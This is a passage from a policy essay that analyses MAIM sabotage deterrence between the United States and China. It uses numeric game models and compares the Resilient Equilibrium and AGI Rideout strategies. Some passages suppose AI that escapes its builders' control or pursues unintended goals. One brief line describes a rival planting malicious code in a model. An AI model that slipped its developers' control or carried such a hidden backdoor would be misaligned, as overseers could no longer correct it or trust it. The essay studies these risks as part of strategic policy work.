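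Chinese participants would be a better source, and their reactions can surprise their American counterparts. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation between American and Chinese teams. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The same could happen if Washington dispersed its AI computing to protect it from attack or put a project under military guard to prevent theft. Americans might see either step as defensive, while Beijing might take it as proof that a bid for dominance had begun.

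### A belief that also encourages racing

MAIM depends on governments believing the prize is large, because otherwise they will not risk a conflict to keep a rival from winning it. But the same belief gives them a reason to race. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, each government is more likely to accelerate if both believe the benefit of being first is enormous. The players in Two Moonshots who feared falling behind showed both a willingness to risk conflict and an urge to race.

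This leads to opposite advice about what to tell Beijing. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney's policies include making China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence and more concerned about them. For people who prefer the race, he lists promises and other measures to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it. Mueller advises a leading country with an insecure rival not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential. A Chinese government that accepted a more modest view of that potential would be calmer, but its threat to sabotage American projects would also be less believable.

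Advocates of MAIM might avoid the problem by talking about loss of control instead of the prize. A government that fears an uncontrollable AI has a reason to stop its rival's project and not to start its own. Delaney's phrase "risks from racing" would cover this message. But the message is hard to separate from claims about the prize, because the usual argument for the danger is that superintelligence would be powerful enough to overcome everyone. A government that accepts this argument and trusts its own engineers may conclude that it should build superintelligence first.

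Mueller notes that the American government has less influence on opinion about AGI than companies and individuals with strong incentives to encourage investment. The Chinese government can read their claims as easily as investors can. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the companies' forecasts and argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that the forecasts are wrong.

Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all doubted that powerful states would show enough foresight to respond aggressively to a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will recognize AI's importance unaided. They argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little prompting, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to AI's importance as American ones. They also expect ideas about what is acceptable to change as the danger becomes clearer, noting that mutual assured destruction would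 have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

The reply is persuasive about spying but less so about the decision to attack, which belongs to political leaders who may not share their analysts' fears. American officials' surprise at DeepSeek's R1 model suggests that even agencies with large budgets can misjudge a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja only assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones, whereas Mazarr and Delaney both describe Chinese experts as more sceptical of a sudden breakthrough.

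If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, MAIM's advocates do little harm by describing a huge prize, since governments would come to believe in it anyway. But a leading state's own security services would reach the same conclusion and have no less reason to recommend a race. Mazarr allows that a single profound threshold in AI development could force one or both sides to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. If governments remained sceptical until then, the danger could be greater, because both sides would only then see how much the leader could win and its rival could lose, and they would have had no time to agree on red lines or inspections.

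## What happens to sabotage deterrence if the prize is smaller or easier to contest?

A government that stops believing in a huge prize may still interfere with its rivals' AI projects. It might rule out missiles but keep hacking, or copy a rival's AI instead of breaking it. Its response depends largely on why the prize is smaller. Being first may bring little benefit, rivals may soon catch up, or the gains may arrive gradually.

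The earlier model can show how these cases differ. In its standard example, a bid succeeds half the time if unopposed, and sabotage stops 80% of the bids that would have succeeded. The rival loses 10 by attacking. The leader loses 2 by bidding and another 8 if the rival attacks. The rival therefore attacks if the prize is above 25, and the leader bids despite the threat if it is above 100.

### A modest prize

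The first country to build very advanced AI might gain higher export earnings, better conventional weapons and more diplomatic influence, but not control over another great power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, states have less reason to take costly or extreme measures out of fear that a rival will reach AGI first.

With a prize of 10, sabotage would save the rival 4 on average (0.8 × 0.5 × 10) but cost it 10, so the rival tolerates the bid. The leader expects to gain 5 for a cost of 2, so it goes ahead. Missile strikes, which cost the attacker 40 in the earlier example, are even harder to justify.

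Cheap covert interference can still be worthwhile, even though it is unlikely to deter anyone. A hack that costs the rival 1 and stops the bid 30% of the time saves the rival 1.5 on average. If the hack costs the leader 1 in repairs, the leader still expects to gain 3.5 from a bid that costs 3 in all. The threat of such a hack deters the leader only if the prize is between about 6.7 and 8.6. A modest prize could therefore lead to frequent interference and very little deterrence.

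Better defences would not necessarily end the interference. Karl Mueller points out that deterrence by denial works only if attacking takes significant resources or carries real risk. Otherwise, a state has little reason not to try, even if it will probably fail. Threats of retaliation are also weak against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But he adds that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much.

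A rival might not need to attack. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American model, or just claim to have done so. Either could make the United States afraid to trust the model with sensitive work, and a false claim would take very little effort.

Losing the threat of physical strikes matters less when there is less to deter, but it could still be serious. In the model, a rival tolerates a bid only if the loss it expects from the bid is at most K/p, the cost of an attack divided by the chance that the attack works. This limit is 12.5 in the standard example and 50 if the only effective attack is a missile strike. It could be far higher if the target is a nuclear power, because attacking one could cost much more. A country might therefore lose its influence across a region and still have no good reason to attack the AI project responsible.

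The two sides may also value the same advantage differently. Delaney notes that a country able to defeat any rival might decide that subduing China was not worth the trouble, since it would have to divert resources from its own rapid growth, give up trade and perhaps risk some of its cities. The leading country would hope to gain fairly little, while China, unable to count on this restraint, might still fear losing everything. In the earlier model, deterrence works best under these conditions.

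### A large prize that rivals can match or steal

Some writers expect AI to be very powerful but doubt that one country will have it to itself for long. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time. Delaney gives this as a reason China might not attack. If China could follow quickly, or keep stealing American models well into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never gain a decisive lead.

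In the standard example, a prize of 60 is large enough for the threat of sabotage to deter the leader. If the rival can spend 2 on trying to copy the winning AI, with a 70% chance of succeeding soon enough to cancel the leader's advantage, the prize falls to 18 on average. Sabotaging the project as well would save the rival only 0.4 × 18 = 7.2, less than the 10 it costs, so the rival relies on copying and the leader bids. Sabotage would become worthwhile again only if the original prize exceeded about 83.

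The rival loses 11 on average, which is half the reduced prize of 18 plus the cost of copying. If copying were impossible, the rival would have good reason to carry out its threat of sabotage, so the leader would hold back and the rival would lose nothing. A moderately good way of catching up can therefore leave a country worse off, because it weakens a threat that would have deterred the leader.

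A thief also needs enough chips, and Delaney suggests that China might not have them. If a chip shortage cut the chance of successful copying from 70% to 30%, the reduced prize would be 42 instead of 18. Sabotage would be worthwhile again, and the threat of it would deter the leader. So American restrictions on chip sales could increase China's motive for sabotage by making the American lead harder to contest.

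The leader also has a reason to attack. Mueller notes that a state which already has AGI might use preventive attacks to preserve its advantage. A leader that holds a prize of 60 and expects a 70% chance of losing it to a follower could save 0.8 × 0.7 × 60 = 33.6 by sabotaging the follower, and would lose 10 by doing so. MAIM mainly concerns attacks in the other direction, by countries that fear a leader's bid for dominance. A country that is only trying to catch up may not be making such a bid, so a red line against bids for dominance would not protect it.

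Physical threats against the leader would become credible again if its rivals expected to lose the ability to catch up. For example, the leader might secure its models against theft, buy up scarce chips and begin an intelligence recursion in the same few months. Each step would make copying less useful, and if the leader took all three, a rival that had been content to follow might decide it had to attack.

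### A prize that arrives in small steps

Suppose the prize of 60 is divided into 12 steps worth 5 each, and each step has an even chance of succeeding. If sabotage stops only the current step, it spares the rival an average loss of 2 but brings it a loss of 10. No single step is worth attacking, even though the prize as a whole would be. This is the danger of salami slicing, which Delaney suggests the United States could exploit by slowly increasing its computing capacity and the size of its training runs.

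If one attack could end the whole programme, a rival that looked ahead might attack early. Stopping all 12 steps would save the rival 24. By the seventh step, only 30 of the prize is left, so an attack would save it 12. At the eighth, the saving would only equal the cost of the attack. To gain anything, the rival therefore has to attack in roughly the first half of the programme, before it has seen most of the evidence.

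The longer the rival waits, the surer it also has to be of the danger to justify an attack. Before the first step, an attack is worthwhile if the rival is about 42% sure that the programme leads to the full prize. At the seventh step, it has to be about 83% sure, because less of the prize is left to save. Waiting for better evidence helps only if the evidence improves faster than the remaining prize shrinks.

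Like Hendrycks and Khoja, Delaney thinks a vague threat can deter. He observes that NATO has no clear rule for when an ally would shoot down a Russian jet or drone, but that Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew nobody would respond. Similarly, a leader that expects to gain 2.5 from its next step might hold back if it saw a one-in-three chance of losing 8.

That threat is only believable, though, if the rival is willing to spend 10 on an attack even when the current step is worth much less. It might do so to protect its reputation or to stop later steps. Shooting down a drone is a fairly limited act compared with bombing a data centre in another great power. Vague threats of hacking are therefore easier to believe than vague threats of air strikes, so the rival will probably interfere in ways that slow the leader without stopping it.

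Mazarr thinks a gradual transition will mainly bring a series of separate dangers. Somebody might use AI to design a lethal pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and an AI might cause serious harm without anyone intending it. He expects other great powers to carry out few of the deliberate attacks, and he does not think any of these dangers would give one country mastery over the others. Striking a rival's data centres would do little to prevent these dangers.

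Gradual progress can still add up to a large prize. Twelve steps worth 5 each total 60, so a country that finds no single step worth resisting could end up far behind. It would then need to keep pace by other means, such as investing more or adopting AI faster.

### Fear that a rival will lose control

Even if being first brings little advantage, a government might sabotage a project because it expects the builder to lose control of the AI. To include this in the model, let m be the chance that an undisturbed bid ends in loss of control, and D the harm this would do to the rival. If sabotage that stops the bid also prevents the loss of control, the rival will attack when

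p(qS + mD) > K.

With a prize of 10, sabotage saves the rival only 4 on average, less than the 10 it costs. If m is 0.1 and D is 100, the rival also expects to lose 10 from an uncontrolled AI. Sabotage then saves 0.8 × (5 + 10) = 12 on average, which is more than it costs, so the threat becomes credible.

But a leader that shared this fear would have no reason to bid. If loss of control would harm both countries equally, the leader would expect to gain 5 from the prize but lose 10 to an uncontrolled AI and 2 to the bid itself. With this prize, the leader bids only if it thinks m is below 3%, while the rival attacks only if it thinks m is above 7.5%. The threat therefore deters only a leader that thinks loss of control is much less likely than its rival does. Such disagreement is plausible, because a government may trust its own engineers more than foreigners do.

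With a slightly larger prize, the threat of sabotage can matter even when the two sides agree about the danger. If the prize is 20, the leader will bid when unopposed if it thinks m is below 8%, and the rival will attack if it thinks m is above 2.5%. If both put m at 5%, the leader would bid if unopposed, but the threat of sabotage deters it.

Fear of losing control could also make a settlement easier. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. Washington could then attribute the slowdown to its own safety concerns, which would be less humiliating than giving in to a threat. *Against racing to AGI* likewise notes that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a country in a race tries to slow only its adversary.

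A government that justifies sabotage on safety grounds may still have to restrain its own AI projects first. If it attacks American projects while expanding its own, Washington will reasonably suspect that it wants to win the race.

Sabotage also removes only part of the danger when several developers can build similar AIs. If five projects each have an independent 3% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%, and disabling one project lowers it only to about 11%. Barnett and Scher think a regime based on threats of sabotage would probably be safer than an arms race, but warn that countries could still build misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its builders did not intend.

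The method of sabotage matters too. Cutting a data centre's power or stopping a training run temporarily reduces the danger, but secretly corrupting a model could leave its builders with an AI they understand less well. A saboteur that feared an uncontrolled AI should therefore avoid corrupting models, though one that wanted only to preserve the balance of power might accept the risk.

A smaller prize therefore removes only one motive for sabotage. Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups using AGI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and less about a war between great powers. That threat gives the great powers a common interest in controlling dangerous capabilities, but it is a poor reason to leave AI projects open to hackers, since thieves could use the same weaknesses.

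### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Mazarr proposes a strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, for a world in which AI advances gradually and unevenly. It has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance:** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects pre-emptively. They cooperate on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new capabilities to subdue others.
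- **Intelligence:** The United States learns as much as it can about foreign AI programmes, watches for misuse and loss of control, and improves its ability to trace attacks.
- **Investment:** The United States keeps developing and using AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- **Resilience:** It protects its AI projects and prepares the rest of society for serious AI incidents, for example by strengthening cybersecurity, infrastructure and disaster recovery.

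Resilience is the most important of these. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD because it requires each side to be ready to attack first. He wants a country to keep enough ways to retaliate that even a rival with superintelligence could not expect to attack it without consequences.

Mazarr accepts that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises to be enough. When the prize is modest, neither side has much reason to break a promise not to attack. The promise would be least reliable if one side suddenly seemed close to lasting dominance. Mazarr thinks such a moment is unlikely, but his strategy also relies on intelligence, investment and resilience in case the promise fails.

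The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, also draws on the Cold War, when a nuclear power that could ride out an attack had less reason to fire first. They propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities as they appear. They want the United States to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

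This approach works only if the prize is contestable, though the prize need not be small. If a rival takes 12 months to field a new weapon and the United States takes nine to counter it, the defence is ready in time. If AI cuts the rival's time to three months but the US time only to six, the United States is exposed for three months. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the strategy, similarly objects that if AI improved itself fast enough, riding out the transition might only postpone strategic irrelevance.

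The reviewer also thinks it is inconsistent to doubt that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on them to spot dangerous military uses early. The tasks differ because a new missile defence needs tests, factories and trained crews, which spies can watch for. But the objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which a country could develop and use without giving much warning.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives another reason an early lead might not last. He argues that countries are competing for the net benefits of AI, its gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. If AI accidents are common, a country that manages them well could overtake the one that first built the most advanced systems. Even a small advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive one. A country that believed this would have less reason to sabotage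 the leader and more reason to prepare for accidents at home.

### Should AI projects be exposed or protected?

The MAIM proposal would have states leave AI projects open to sabotage, whereas Mazarr wants to protect them so that nobody can launch a pre-emptive strike. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a race between opaque, heavily hardened projects would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. Mueller accepts that a state cannot both make its projects as safe as possible from attack and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals.

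Delaney argues that those who prefer MAIM to an American race should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, because it would keep rival governments from watching AI projects and might leave missiles as their only way to stop one. Delaney's advice to those who prefer the race is to harden data centres in advance, invest in training that can run across many sites, and threaten severe retaliation for any attack.

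The table compares exposed projects, where sabotage works 80% of the time, with protected ones, where it works 10% of the time. The other figures come from the standard example, and the table leaves out loss of control and the cost of protection.

| Prize | Exposed projects | Rival's average loss | Protected projects | Rival's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Unopposed bid | 7.5 | Unopposed bid | 7.5 |
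| 60 | Deterrence | 0 | Unopposed bid | 30 |
| 150 | Bid and sabotage | 25 | Unopposed bid | 75 |
| 300 | Bid and sabotage | 40 | Bid and sabotage | 145 |

When the prize is 15, leaving projects exposed to sabotage does not help, because nobody would attack them over such a small prize. At 60, exposure works as intended under MAIM, while protection leaves the rival with a large loss. At 150, protection prevents a fight, but only because the rival has no useful way to resist. At 300, neither policy prevents a fight.

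The case for protecting AI projects from sabotage is therefore strongest if the prize is modest, or if a fight would be worse than letting the leader win. Mazarr argues for both, as he doubts that AI will bring sudden mastery and thinks attacks on AI projects would be profoundly risky. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, predicts a much larger prize and treats an unopposed bid as less acceptable. But a very large prize also undermines the paper's recommendation, because the leader may bid even if its project is exposed to sabotage.

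Mueller argues that most measures to protect AI projects should not make rivals feel insecure, because they provide little offensive power. Walls and backup generators fit that description, but a rival also cares about the AI they protect. Whether protection makes the rivalry more stable therefore depends on what the rival thinks the AI can do. Protecting an AI that can design ordinary weapons might do little harm to the balance of power, but protecting one that could disarm a nuclear rival might let its owner strike first.

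Governments may also struggle to carry out either policy. Mueller notes that the American AI ecosystem is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult. Hardening it could also be difficult, because companies might resist paying for protection and attackers could look for whatever remained exposed. The likely result is partial hardening, which, judging by the earlier model, can be worse than none.

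The fear of losing control of AI adds to MAIM's case for leaving AI projects open to sabotage. If a project is dangerous whoever wins the race, its rivals have reason to want a way to stop it even when the prize is only 15. Protecting the project from sabotage could remove that option. Mazarr's strategy includes work on keeping AI under control, but a rival would have to trust that this work had succeeded.

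### The cost of preparing for a danger that never comes

MAIM's defenders can reply that the regime is meant for the dangerous case and has little downside if that case never arises. Hendrycks and Khoja tie threats of sabotage to especially risky work, such as an intelligence recursion. If nobody attempts a recursion, or if it proves harmless, governments need not carry out the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, and that intelligence agencies would spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks anyway.

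This is a good reason to keep a limited ability to sabotage, but a weaker reason to leave AI projects exposed. Mueller points out that a country might attack a rival's AI industry during a war over something else, such as Taiwan. A state that had kept its data centres vulnerable for the sake of MAIM would then suffer more damage, even if neither side was close to superintelligence. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf also had little to do with a bid for AI dominance.

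False alarms are potentially a much greater cost. As an illustration, assume there is a 10% chance of a dangerous bid that would do harm worth 200 to the two countries together, and that MAIM would prevent half of this harm. The regime would then be worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 on average. This has to be weighed against the chance of a mistaken attack in the other 90% of cases:

| Result of a mistaken attack | Combined cost to both countries | Chance of a mistake at which MAIM stops being worthwhile |
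|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 18 | About 62% |
| Missile strikes | 98 | About 11% |
| Nuclear war | 10,000 | About 0.1% |

The first two costs come from the earlier model, and the third is an illustrative figure for a far worse outcome. A government could accept many mistakes that lead only to covert sabotage in exchange for some protection against a rare disaster, but even a one-in-900 chance of a mistake that leads to nuclear war cancels the benefit. MAIM's defenders therefore have a strong reply as long as covert sabotage works, but a much weaker one if states have to rely on missiles.

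A small prize does not prevent false alarms if governments believe it is large. In the standard example, a government that thinks the prize is 60 will attack an exposed project once it is about 42% sure that the project is a bid. If the project is protected so that sabotage works only 10% of the time, the same government won't attack even if it is certain the project is a bid. Protecting AI projects can therefore prevent mistaken attacks, but it also prevents justified ones. This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that the danger of mistakes comes from the race and not from MAIM.

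Inspection could reduce this risk, as MAIM's defenders hope. But Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled that inspectors could not check compliance without exposing commercial and military secrets. States that think the prize is modest may be unwilling to risk those secrets, since they see little danger for inspection to prevent. If new evidence then suddenly convinced one of them that the prize was large, they could enter a crisis with no inspectors in place.
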